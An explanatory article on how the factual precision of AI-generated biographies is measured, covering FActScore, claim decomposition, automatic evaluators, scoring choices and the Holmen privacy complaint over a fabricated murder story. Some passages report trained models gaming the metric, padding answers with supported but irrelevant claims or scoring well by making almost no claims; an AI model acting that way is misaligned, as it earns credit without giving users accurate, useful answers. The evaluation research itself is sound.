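# Measuring the factual precision of AI-generated biographies

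## What is measured, and why biographies are used

Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that a chosen body of evidence supports. To measure it in AI-generated biographies, researchers ask a language model (a program that produces text by predicting one word after another) for a biography, split it into separate claims and check each one. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave models the instruction "Tell me a bio of", followed by a name, and counted how many of the claims Wikipedia supported. Their measure, usually written FActScore, remains in use. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used 495 of its biography prompts to compare five ways of training models to make fewer factual errors.

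*It's All Training* (2026), which describes a new model and its evaluation, gives an example. The prompt was "What do you know about Scipio Africanus?", and the model's answer began by calling him a Roman general and statesman who rose to prominence during the Second Punic War. A second, stronger model then split the answer into short sentences: Scipio was a Roman general, Scipio was a Roman statesman, Scipio lived from 236 to 183 BCE, and so on. It compared each sentence with the Wikipedia article on Scipio and labelled it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The score was the fraction of sentences labelled supported. Each answer typically produced between 5 and 25 sentences.

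### Claims and the evidence for them

A claim is a statement from the biography that a reader can check on its own. Min and colleagues call a short sentence that conveys one piece of information an "atomic fact". The name is slightly misleading, since an atomic fact can be false. Splitting the text into these units is called decomposition.

The knowledge source is the text that claims are checked against. *FactCorrector* (2026) lists Wikipedia, Google Search and a searchable collection of documents as possible sources, and counts a claim as supported if at least one passage in the source supports it beyond dispute. Min and colleagues deliberately defined precision relative to the source because sources conflict and, in their view, a statement should be tested against a source that its readers trust. An unsupported claim may still be true, because the source may not cover the matter. A score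 also means little unless the reader knows which source was used. When Amatya and colleagues varied the evidence source, scores changed more than they did under any of the five training methods.

Take an invented biography of an invented person:

> Edda Vornholt was a German botanist, born in Lübeck in 1904. She studied at the University of Kiel, took her doctorate in 1929 and later falsified specimens. She catalogued the mosses of Iceland, wrote a book about them and died in 1978.

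Those three sentences hold ten claims. Suppose that the knowledge source is an encyclopedia with an article on Vornholt.

| | Claim | Evidence in the encyclopedia | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She was a botanist | States it | Supported |
| 2 | She was German | States it | Supported |
| 3 | Her birthplace was Lübeck | States it | Supported |
| 4 | Her birth year was 1904 | States it | Supported |
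| 5 | She studied at the University of Kiel | States it | Supported |
| 6 | She took her doctorate in 1929 | States it | Supported |
| 7 | She falsified specimens | Nothing on the matter | Unsupported |
| 8 | She catalogued the mosses of Iceland | States it | Supported |
| 9 | She wrote a book about those mosses | States it | Supported |
| 10 | She died in 1978 | Gives 1987 | Unsupported |

If eight of a biography's ten claims have support, its factual precision is 80%. A single true-or-false verdict on the whole text would be "false", as it would for a biography with nine wrong claims out of ten. Min and colleagues illustrate the problem with two texts that score 66.7% and 10.0% by their count. Both score zero under a rule that every piece of information must have support.

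Judging whole sentences as right or wrong is of limited help because one sentence can contain both correct and incorrect information. Only the first of the three sentences about Vornholt is entirely right, so a sentence count gives 33%, and what the other two get right does not count. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Some researchers add a label for partial support, but annotators tend to disagree about where it applies.

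Another option is to grade the whole biography. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), a model compares the biography with a Wikipedia text and scores its accuracy from 1 to 5. A score of 4 means that most claims are supported and any errors are minor. Most of the claims about Vornholt are supported, but an accusation of scientific fraud is not a minor error, so it is unclear what score the text should get. No score would show an editor which claim to remove, whereas ten separate verdicts would single out claims 7 and 10.

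One weakness of the percentage is that it weighs every claim equally, which Min and colleagues state as an assumption of their measure. The fraud accusation and the wrong year of death each lower the biography's score by one tenth.

### What precision leaves out

Precision concerns only what the model wrote. Factual recall is the share of necessary facts that a biography includes. If a proper account of Vornholt's life needed twenty facts, the text above would have a recall of 8 out of 20, or 40%. If the text said only "Edda Vornholt was a German botanist", its precision would be 100% but its recall would be 10%. There is rarely an agreed list of what belongs in a biography, so evaluators often choose a number *K* and divide the number of supported claims by it, capping the result at 1.

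A real example from Min and colleagues is a short biography of Mary I of England. It was largely accurate and explained how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen, which is arguably what a reader most needs to know.

A model may also abstain, meaning that it declines to write the biography, for instance because it has no information about the person. Min and colleagues leave such responses out of the average, so a model that answers only about famous people may look more precise than one that attempts everybody. Abstaining may well be the best response when the person is obscure, but precision alone doesn't show how often a model abstained. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the precision figure.

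A supported claim may still not belong in the biography. Amatya and colleagues examined a model that was rewarded in training for any supported claim, whether or not the claim answered the prompt. They found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points across all the methods that produced long answers.

### Checking by machine

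Min and colleagues first paid people to do all of this by hand, at about $4 per biography. This is expensive because somebody has to look up every claim, and a text contains between 26 and 41 claims on average, depending on the model. For large comparisons, researchers use an evaluator, an automatic pipeline that splits the text into claims, finds evidence, judges the claims and computes the score.

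A retrieval program searches the knowledge source for the passages most likely to bear on a claim. A second language model, the verifier, then checks the claim. In one of the designs that Min and colleagues tested, it receives the retrieved passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". For claim 10 about Vornholt, retrieval should return the passage with her year of death, and the verifier should answer "False". Without the passage, the verifier would have to rely on what it learned about her in training, which for most people is not much.

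Retrieval may miss the passage that supports or contradicts a claim, or the verifier may misread it. The score then partly reflects the evaluator's errors rather than the biography's.

### Why biographies

Min and colleagues give three reasons for choosing biographies. First, biographies contain specific facts, such as birthplaces, degrees and offices, and people can usually agree on whether a text supports them. Agreement is much harder to reach on an assessment of somebody's influence. Second, researchers can vary the subject's nationality, profession and degree of fame widely while keeping the task the same. Third, Wikipedia covers many people reasonably well without contradicting itself too often, so it can serve as the single reference for a large sample.

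These reasons are partly a matter of convenience, and they limit what the results mean. Min and colleagues accept that their method does not suit nuanced or debatable matters, or sources whose texts frequently conflict. They also drew their sample from people with Wikipedia pages. Most people do not have one, but a model will often write about them anyway.

### When the error is about a real person

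According to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in August 2024, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It answered that two boys aged 7 and 10 had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen, their father, had received a 21-year sentence for murdering them and attempting to murder his third son.

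The Vienna-based privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. According to the complaint, no such crime took place, and nobody had ever accused him of one. But Holmen does have three sons, and Trondheim is his home town. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to a real one. When he complained to OpenAI, he got a stock reply.

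noyb based its complaint on the accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which Norway also applies. The principle requires anyone who processes personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict the processing of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine.

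OpenAI responded that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepted that ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story now that it searched the web for information about people, but objected that the false information might remain inside the model, where Holmen could not check. After an earlier complaint about a public figure's wrong date of birth, according to noyb, OpenAI had said that it could block the information in answers to certain prompts but could not correct it.

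There is no decision yet on the complaint. noyb had argued that the case belonged in Norway because OpenAI's Dublin office mostly did sales work and had no real say over the model, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead authority. The latest entry on noyb's case page is dated 30 June 2025, and the group still listed the complaint as pending in late 2026.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial authorities also examined whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to keep generated information about individuals accurate. Their *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covered the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The regulators found factual inaccuracies about individuals, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*. OpenAI agreed to explain more clearly how users can challenge the accuracy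 of an answer, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*.

Holmen's case also shows that a percentage may indicate little about harm. If the answer were split into claims, it would score above zero, because it gave his nationality, his home town and the number of his sons correctly. Those same details could persuade someone who knew him slightly that the rest was true. Holmen said he was most scared that someone might read the answer and believe it.

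### Three families of method

Methods for checking biographies differ mainly in what they compare a claim with. Fixed-corpus methods such as FActScore use a stored body of text, usually a copy of Wikipedia from a known date. Other researchers can repeat the check exactly, but it does not work for people the corpus does not cover. Web-search methods such as SAFE and VeriScore look for evidence online; in the tests by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore checked each claim against ten search results. Searching the web covers more people, but the evidence can change between runs. Sampling methods use no outside evidence. They ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that a claim is true. Min and colleagues compared their evaluator with a sampling method by Manakul and colleagues (2023) and pointed out that the sampling method needs access to the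 model under test. For someone like Holmen, about whom there was little to look up, repeated questions might have shown whether the murder story was a one-off, but the story would have been false even if it had appeared in every answer.

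## Choosing the people and computing the score: the FActScore study

Min and colleagues chose 183 people for the human study behind FActScore. They began with Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, and kept only people with a Wikipedia page. They sorted these candidates into 20 categories, combining five bands of frequency, a rough measure of fame, with four regions of citizenship: North America, Europe and the Middle East, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and Africa. They then drew people at random, giving each category the same chance, so each holds about nine people.

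A person's band depended on the larger of two numbers, their mentions in Wikipedia and the views of their page. Either number alone could make someone look more obscure than they are, for instance when the software that counts mentions fails to match a name to the right person. The bands rise in powers of ten, from "very rare" (below 100) and "rare" (100 to 1,000) up to "very frequent" (100,000 or more). The paper mentions five bands but lists only four, probably because a line was left out, and none of the four covers values from 1,000 to 10,000.

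Drawing equally from all the categories ensures that there are enough obscure people to measure, but the average score then represents neither the biographies that users typically ask for nor the typical person on Wikipedia. ChatGPT's precision ranged from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. In a sample of only those two groups, ChatGPT would score about 74% if there were nine famous people for every obscure one, and about 22% if the ratio were reversed.

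### From prompt to label

The three models were InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine. Min and colleagues prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" and a name, without specifying which person of that name they meant. They used a set of rules to identify and remove refusals, and left the other answers unchanged. Their percentages imply that InstructGPT declined once, PerplexityAI 17 times and ChatGPT 26 times. That leaves 157 biographies by ChatGPT, which matches the number in *TriQua* (2026), which uses the same biographies to test a newer evaluator.

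InstructGPT then drafted a list of atomic facts for each biography, which human annotators revised. They split the model's facts in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. InstructGPT's biographies averaged 26.3 atomic facts, ChatGPT's 34.7 and PerplexityAI's 40.8, for a total of about 17,000.

A separate group of annotators gave each claim one of three labels. Supported means that text in English Wikipedia shows the claim is definitely correct. Not-supported covers claims that Wikipedia contradicts or does not settle. Irrelevant means that the claim is unrelated to the prompt, or no longer related to it. Annotators did not check irrelevant claims, which would have to be removed from the biography even if they were true.

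Annotators had to search across Wikipedia, beyond the subject's own page, and ignore other sources and their own knowledge. Half-truths counted as Not-supported. For example, the claim that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced is misleading unless the text also mentions that they remarried. Annotators could be more generous with matters of opinion. They could accept a film as an actor's breakthrough if it was at least one of the important films of his career.

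A sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia shows how the labels work. It said she had appeared in three television programmes, and it broke down into eight claims. Four were Supported: she had appeared in various shows, she had appeared in one called *ASAP*, the letters stood for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party", and *ASAP* was a television show. Her appearances in the other two programmes were Not-supported. The sentence also implied that those two programmes were television shows. Both of these claims may well be true, but they were Irrelevant because facts about the programmes do not belong in her biography unless she appeared in them.

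A claim could also be Irrelevant because it concerned somebody else. When asked about John Estes, one model described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*, and annotators gave all four claims in the sentence that label. They also used it for repetition, which could include a model repeating an annotator's correction, because annotators corrected the text as they went along. For example, a model might give the wrong first film for the actor Brad Johnson, and the annotator would replace it with the right one, *Nam Angels*. If the model then named *Nam Angels* in a later sentence, the annotator would mark that correct claim Irrelevant.

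### Cost and agreement

The annotators were freelancers who earned between $15 and $25 an hour. Those who labelled claims had experience in fact-checking, and every worker had to pass a two-hour qualification test. Putting the three models' biographies of one person in a single task saved time, and each task took about 25 minutes. At $4 per biography, the 505 biographies would have cost around $2,000.

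Min and colleagues had two people label the same claims for a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. These raw percentages include agreement by chance. Most of PerplexityAI's claims were Supported, so two annotators assigning labels at random in the overall proportions would agree about 55% of the time, compared with 39% for InstructGPT. PerplexityAI's text was therefore harder to judge than its eight-point gap with InstructGPT suggests.

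About 70% of the disagreements came from debatable claims, such as "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". Fischer's Wikipedia page is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", and he is widely known for inventing the metal detector. But Alexander Graham Bell had built one decades earlier, and Fischer's real contribution was to commercialise it. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the claim is supported.

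### The formula and its assumptions

Let *y* be a biography and *C* the knowledge source. The biography's precision is

*f*(*y*) = number of claims in *y* that *C* supports ÷ number of all claims in *y*

and the model's score is

FActScore = average of *f*(*y*) over all prompts to which the model responds.

The condition at the end removes refusals from the calculation. If a model declines 99 prompts and writes one flawless biography, it scores 100%.

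FActScore averages the scores of individual biographies, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model writes one biography with 9 supported claims out of 10 and another with 20 out of 40. FActScore gives the average of 90% and 50%, which is 70%. Pooling all the claims would give 29 out of 50, or 58%. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which tests models in English and Hindi, pools the claims and leaves out biographies that contain no claims. Its "factual precision" is therefore a different quantity from FActScore, although both are percentages of supported claims.

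Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula:

1. Whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate.
2. Every claim is equally important.
3. Pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap with each other.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps all three assumptions. They hold only roughly, even for biographies. The Fischer example contradicts the assumption that support is beyond debate, although the high overall agreement suggests that such cases are uncommon. Wikipedia is also not always consistent. It gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australian ambassador to the Holy See. Such conflicts accounted for about 5% of the annotators' disagreements.

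### Three scores from 2023

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. PerplexityAI's score surprised Min and colleagues because the system could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Its citations were also little help in judging whether a sentence was supported, since they accompanied 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

The study's scores are now out of date. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave error rates for newer models on the FActScore prompts. Without web search, 2.8% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 6.7% for GPT-4.1, 23.5% for o3 and 38.7% for o4-mini. With search, OpenAI reported rates of 1.0% for GPT-5's reasoning version and 5.7% for o3.

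The 2.8% cannot be converted into a FActScore of 97.2% and compared with ChatGPT's 58.3%, because the two measures count claims differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the model o3 first listed only claims relevant to the prompt. Another instance of o3 then looked them up on the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. Irrelevant claims were therefore not counted, and the evidence was much broader than Wikipedia. The published rate also covers only incorrect claims, while FActScore's Not-supported label includes claims that nobody could verify. Models have very probably improved since 2023, but these figures cannot show by how much.

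### What goes into the denominator

The label counts that Min and colleagues published show how much the scores depend on the treatment of irrelevant claims and refusals. The first five columns of figures below are theirs, in per cent, and the last two are recalculations.

| Model | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | Published FActScore | Score without irrelevant claims | Score with refusals as zero |
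|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 42.3 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 | 50.0 |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 71.5 | 85.4 | 64.9 |

ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts, and dividing 50.0 by 85.8 gives the published score of 58.3%. The denominator must therefore include irrelevant claims, which lower the score just as unsupported ones do. Without them, the denominator would be 77.5 (50.0 plus 27.5) and the score would be about 64.5%. The figures in that column are approximate because they come from dividing averages, whereas FActScore averages each biography's own fraction. If refusals count as biographies with no supported claims, ChatGPT scores 50.0%.

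The three models rank in the same order under every version of the score, but the gaps between them change considerably. Excluding irrelevant claims widens PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT from 13 points to 21. Counting refusals as zero cuts ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT from the published 16 points to 8. The scoring rule therefore affects how much search seems to improve the accuracy of biographies and how much ChatGPT seems to improve on InstructGPT.

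Counting irrelevant claims as errors seems harsh in Garcia's case, because the model loses marks twice for each wrong programme, once for her appearance and once for the statement that the programme exists on television. But if a reader asks about John Estes and gets the life of William Estes, leaving out the irrelevant claims would hide the mistake. It could even leave no claims at all, so that the fraction became 0 divided by 0. PerplexityAI often copied search results about other matters, and 24.7% of its biographies contained irrelevant sentences, compared with 0.5% for InstructGPT and 1.3% for ChatGPT. Much of PerplexityAI's jump to 85.4% may therefore come from ignoring a real fault.

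Removing irrelevant claims can lower a precision score rather than raise it. This happened in the tests by Amatya and colleagues, whose evaluator had been giving credit for irrelevant claims that were supported. The annotators in the 2023 study gave no credit for such claims.

### Rare people and late claims

Precision fell with rarity for all three models. Min and colleagues expected this for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which had to rely on what they had learned in training. But PerplexityAI's precision also halved between the most familiar people and the rarest, even though it could look people up. Measured by whole sentences, the relative drop was 64%. Earlier work on short questions, by Kandpal and colleagues (2022) and Mallen and colleagues (2023), had found that models with access to documents do well on rare subjects, but finding one fact about an obscure person is evidently easier than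 writing a whole biography.

Precision also fell between the beginning and the end of a biography. This is probably because biographies tend to open with facts such as nationality and profession, which occur often in the training text, and because an early mistake might lead the model to make more.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested these explanations by asking GPT-4o about the same 183 people. Their evaluator accepted evidence from the web as well as Wikipedia, so its scores are not comparable with those of 2023, but the pattern was similar, with a precision of 97.1% in the first sentence and 90.8% in the rest. They then planted errors in the first sentence, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the text was 91.2%, practically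 the same as without the planted errors. A claim that followed an unsupported one was slightly more likely to be unsupported too (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no significant effect on later claims.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly runs out of things it knows well. Precision was 94.5% when they asked for about 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for about 500, which fits the idea that the model gives its most reliable facts first. However, the planted errors were rather mild. A wrong birthday need not affect the account of an actor's films, but a mistake about who the person is, as with John Estes, can make everything that follows wrong.

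### Repeating the exercise

A researcher who repeats the study has to decide whom to sample. Sampling equally from each frequency band suits comparing models, because it shows where they fail. Estimating how often a typical user will read something wrong would require a different sample, one that reflects what users ask. In either case, publishing the score for each band is sensible because it lets others apply their own weights.

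The number of people matters more than the number of claims. Claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together, so 30 claims about one botanist are much weaker evidence than one claim each about 30 botanists. *It's All Training*, which uses 500 subjects, therefore calculates its margins of error by resampling subjects rather than claims. Min and colleagues scored a second set of 500 people automatically and also drew random subsets of 40, 100 and 200. The ranking of twelve models and a set of human-written biographies mostly stayed the same in these subsets. But some of those models had very different scores, and a sample of 40 is unlikely to distinguish between two good models.

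The wording of the prompt needs equal care. If the prompt gives only a name, the model may confuse people who share it, so adding a profession or a year of birth may help. But the model can then repeat this information and earn credit for it. The score should therefore exclude any claim already given in the prompt.

Some variations change the task more than they appear to. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a concise biography with only facts the model is confident about, describes the subject as well known, and includes a short life of Albert Einstein as an example. The score then depends partly on how well the model can separate reliable claims from guesses. *KARLA* (2026) reports FActScore for only the first 100 names, limits each biography to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and begins the biography in the prompt with the person's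 name followed by "is". The limit alone could raise precision, because later claims are more often wrong. Such changes may be justified, but the results should not go in the same table as scores from the original prompt.

Refusals are the hardest responses to score. Excluding them rewards avoidance, but counting them as zero gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as an entirely made-up biography. Researchers have not agreed on a rule. Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods, one of which came with a measure that gives credit for refusals and another with a measure that excludes them.

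Answers that contain hardly any claims raise the same difficulty. One of the five methods, FAITH, had the highest biography precision in the comparison, 37%, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography. The untrained model had a precision of 35%, with 12 supported claims. On a set of general factual requests, FAITH's precision was 10% if answers without claims counted as zero and 78% if they were left out. In a less extreme case from *Truth in Contrast*, a model's precision in Hindi rose from 27.5% to 33.7% after extra training on material about cities, while its correct claims per person fell from 3.2 to 1.1.

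No single rule solves this, so the abstention rate and the number of claims should be reported with precision. In the automatic test on 500 people, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 answered 88% of the prompts with an average of 61 claims per answer, while ChatGPT answered 84% with an average of 37. Precision alone would have made the two look equally useful. One can also compare two models fairly by calculating their precision on only the people both wrote about.

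It would help to split the label that the original annotators used for irrelevant claims. Claims that merely depend on an earlier error could be excluded from the score, since it already counts that error. Claims about another person or subject should stay in the denominator. Splitting the label would mean more work for the annotators, but they have to read the claim anyway.

The most serious restriction is that each person must have a Wikipedia page, which excludes most people, including Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Even the "very rare" band consists of people whom Wikipedia's editors considered notable, so we cannot infer from ChatGPT's 16% how it would perform on somebody who has left almost no public trace. One way to avoid the requirement is to collect the evidence separately. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) checks Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies of 524 computer scientists against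 lists of facts that Du and colleagues (2023) had gathered about them. The score is the share of the listed facts with which the biography is consistent. Because the check starts from the list and not from the model's claims, it misses inventions about anything outside the list.

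## Splitting a biography into checkable claims

FActScore divides by the number of claims in a biography, so someone first has to list those claims. Two careful people can produce lists of very different lengths from the same text. Making the list usually takes four steps, although evaluators order them differently and some skip steps.

The first step is to cut the text into sentences. A language model then receives each sentence with a few worked examples and an instruction to break it into separate facts. Given the last sentence about Edda Vornholt, the model should return three claims: she catalogued the mosses of Iceland, she wrote a book about them, and she died in 1978.

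The third step replaces pronouns and similar words with what they refer to. A search program can't use "She wrote a book about them", because it names neither the author nor the mosses, so the evaluator rewrites it as "Edda Vornholt wrote a book about the mosses of Iceland". Researchers call this decontextualisation, because the claim no longer needs the text around it. In the last step, the evaluator drops anything that nobody could check. An example would be a claim that Vornholt's book still inspires all who love nature, which no encyclopedia could confirm or refute.

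FActScore does little beyond the first two steps. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the approach beyond biographies and added a stage for each of the remaining two steps. VeriScore, also from 2024, gives the model the neighbouring sentences while it extracts claims, so it needs no separate rewriting stage. Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) restores the context before splitting the sentence, which seems sensible because "them" is easier to interpret while the text mentioning the mosses is still available.

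| Evaluator | How it restores context | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | No separate stage | Nothing at this point |
| SAFE | Rewrites vague references after splitting | Claims that fail a check for relevance to the prompt |
| VeriScore | Reads the surrounding sentences during extraction | Statements that nobody could verify |
| Claimify | Restores it before splitting | Content that its first stage does not select |

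The VeriScore paper criticizes SAFE's relevance check because, as Amatya and colleagues report, it also removes many verifiable claims. But VeriScore keeps verifiable claims that have nothing to do with the person.

### Nested and trivial claims

Asking a model for "independent facts" does not ensure that it returns them. Even the worked examples in the prompt that Min and colleagues used contain many overlapping claims. One example splits a sentence about the four American football teams that a man named McCoy played for into eight claims. Each team appears twice, once in a claim such as "McCoy played for the Broncos" and once with "during his professional career" added. Another example splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into five increasingly detailed claims. The first is that he became an astronaut, the second is that he became one of the third group of astronauts, and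 the last includes NASA and the year 1963.

Another example describes a successful producer and engineer who had worked with Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift. It yields ten claims. One, "He is successful", is an opinion. Three others state that Nelson, McGraw and Swift are artists. A verifier that checked only whether each claim was true would accept those three even if the producer had never worked with them.

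The human annotators in the 2023 study had to judge overlapping claims by what each one added. Suppose a biography says that somebody won a Grammy in 2013, but he actually won an Academy Award that year. "He won the Grammy Award" is Not-supported, but "He won the Grammy Award in 2013" counts as Supported because it adds only the year, which is right. A verifier that takes claims literally would reject both. The annotators also merged the model's draft facts almost twice as often as they split them, which suggests that the drafts were more often too fine or repetitive than too coarse.

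### One sentence, three scores

Suppose that Vornholt's biography also contains this sentence:

> During her career, Vornholt worked in Kiel, Copenhagen and Oslo, and she retired in 1969.

The encyclopedia confirms everything except that she worked in Oslo. It lists Bergen instead. Here are three ways to split the sentence, with the unsupported claims in italics.

| Split | Claims | Supported | Precision |
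|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | *She worked in Kiel, Copenhagen and Oslo during her career*; she retired in 1969 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Fine, in the style of the McCoy example | She worked in Kiel; she worked in Kiel during her career; she worked in Copenhagen; she worked in Copenhagen during her career; *she worked in Oslo*; *she worked in Oslo during her career*; she retired in 1969 | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Deduplicated | She worked in Kiel; she worked in Copenhagen; *she worked in Oslo*; she retired in 1969 | 3 of 4 | 75% |

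The coarse split gives a low score because one wrong city means the model gets no credit for the two right ones. The fine split's score is much closer to the deduplicated split's, but this is partly luck. Suppose instead that all three cities are right and the year of retirement is wrong. The coarse split still gives 50% and the deduplicated split 75%, but the fine split now gives 6 out of 7, or 86%, because its score depends on whether the list repeats the wrong detail.

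Duplicates are easy to remove here because "during her career" adds nothing. The chain about Collins is harder to fix. Its longest claim implies the other four, but keeping only that one would bring back the coarse split's problem, since a wrong year would make the whole claim false. It is better to reword the chain so that each claim adds one detail, for instance that NASA selected Collins and that the year was 1963.

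### Six ways of splitting the same biographies

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much the splitting method matters. They took the biographies of 500 people that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models, split each biography in six ways, and scored every version with the same verifier.

Five of the methods prompt a language model. One uses FActScore's own prompt, two use instructions from other published work, and a fourth adds a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Wanner and colleagues designed the fifth, which draws on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which an atomic fact is either a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. It also draws on neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of meaning that breaks a sentence into small statements of this kind joined by "and". They rewrote FActScore's 21 worked examples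 by hand to follow these principles. The sixth method, PredPatt, extracts claims from the grammar of the sentence and uses a language model only to turn the results into readable English.

To compare the lists, they counted the claims per biography that the original sentences supported, a measure they call DecompScore. The verifier checks each claim against the sentence it came from instead of a Wikipedia passage, so DecompScore reflects only whether the biography makes the claim, not whether the claim is true.

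| Method | Claims per biography that the original sentence supports |
|---|---|
| Russell-inspired prompt | 42.3 |
| FActScore's prompt | about 32 |
| Another instruction with FActScore's examples | about 32 |
| PredPatt | 29.2 |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 27.1 |
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.0 |

One method split the biographies into 20 claims and another split the same biographies into 42. FActScore values also changed with the method, even though the models' answers and the verifier stayed the same. The Russell-inspired prompt produced the most claims but a lower FActScore than most of the other methods, so finer splitting did not always raise the score.

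Wanner and colleagues argue that the best decomposition gives the best estimate of a biography's precision, and they favour their own method. DecompScore alone is not quite enough to show that their method is best, because it rewards producing many claims that follow from the text, and listing each of McCoy's teams twice would raise the score. The researchers therefore also read through the claims from two sentences, one about Alfred Hitchcock and one about the mathematician John Nash. FActScore's prompt produced many claims about Nash, but some repeated earlier claims with a detail added. Only the Russell-inspired prompt separated "suspenseful" from "thrilling" in the description of Hitchcock's films, though it may not be necessary to check those two words separately.

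A splitter can also leave claims out or invent them. Wanner and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that calls Charles Babbage "a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". If a splitter returned only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", the sentence would get a perfect score despite its errors. If it added "Charles Babbage was a dancer", the writing model would be penalized for a claim it never wrote. Only 86% of the claims PredPatt produced followed from the original text. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil" and the sentence about Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

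A simple remedy is to first check each claim against the sentence it came from and delete any that the sentence does not support. This filtering raised FActScore in most cases and never lowered it by more than 0.2%. It removed an average of only 1.2 of the 43.5 claims per biography that the Russell-inspired prompt produced. It cannot recover claims that the splitter left out.

The worked examples in the prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. The two methods that used FActScore's examples with different instructions produced identical lists for the sentence about Nash. Reducing the number of fixed examples from seven to one changed FActScore by only 0.06%, so the style of the examples apparently matters more than their number. A paper that describes its splitter only as "a prompted model" therefore omits the examples, which seem to affect the split most.

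### How much context to restore

Replacing a pronoun with a name is sometimes not enough to identify the person. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, evidence about a different Ann Jansson may appear to confirm it. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" makes clear who is meant. Adding her date of birth and club would be more precise, but a document would then have to confirm those details too, and most documents about her will not mention when she was born.

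Gunjal and Durrett turn this into two requirements. Decontextuality requires that the rewritten claim mean on its own what it meant in the original text. If several rewritings meet that requirement, minimality selects the one that the most documents fully support. Gunjal and Durrett call a claim that meets both requirements a molecular fact.

Nobody can list every document that supports a claim, so in practice two prompts approximate the rule. The first asks GPT-4 Turbo whether several people share the name and, if so, what kind of detail would tell them apart, such as a profession or a year of birth. The second adds that detail to the claim. This probably works less well for obscure people, since the model may fail to identify their namesakes.

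Their first experiment measured the harm from adding too much context to a claim. They used FActScore's method to extract 812 claims from a collection of ChatGPT answers on general subjects, then restored the claims' context with either a simple prompt or the one from SAFE. Some of the rewritten claims gained an extra fact. For instance, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim that the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album was released in 2018, which also asserts that the album is a compilation. For such cases, a language model wrote an article that supported the rest of the answer but not the extra fact. If the article supported the short claim but not the rewritten one, the added context was responsible for the failure.

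This happened to 13.4% of all claims with the simple prompt and 3.9% with SAFE's. Gunjal and Durrett read these cases and judged that 72.5% and 43.8% of them, respectively, did contain more than they needed. That leaves about 9.7% and 1.7% of all claims, in line with the paper's reported average of 6%. At that rate, if the failures were independent, an answer with 15 claims would have a 60% chance of containing at least one. But the articles left out exactly the detail that would cause trouble, so ordinary evidence should cause fewer failures. The difference between the two prompts is probably more useful, because it shows that a stricter instruction avoids much of the problem.

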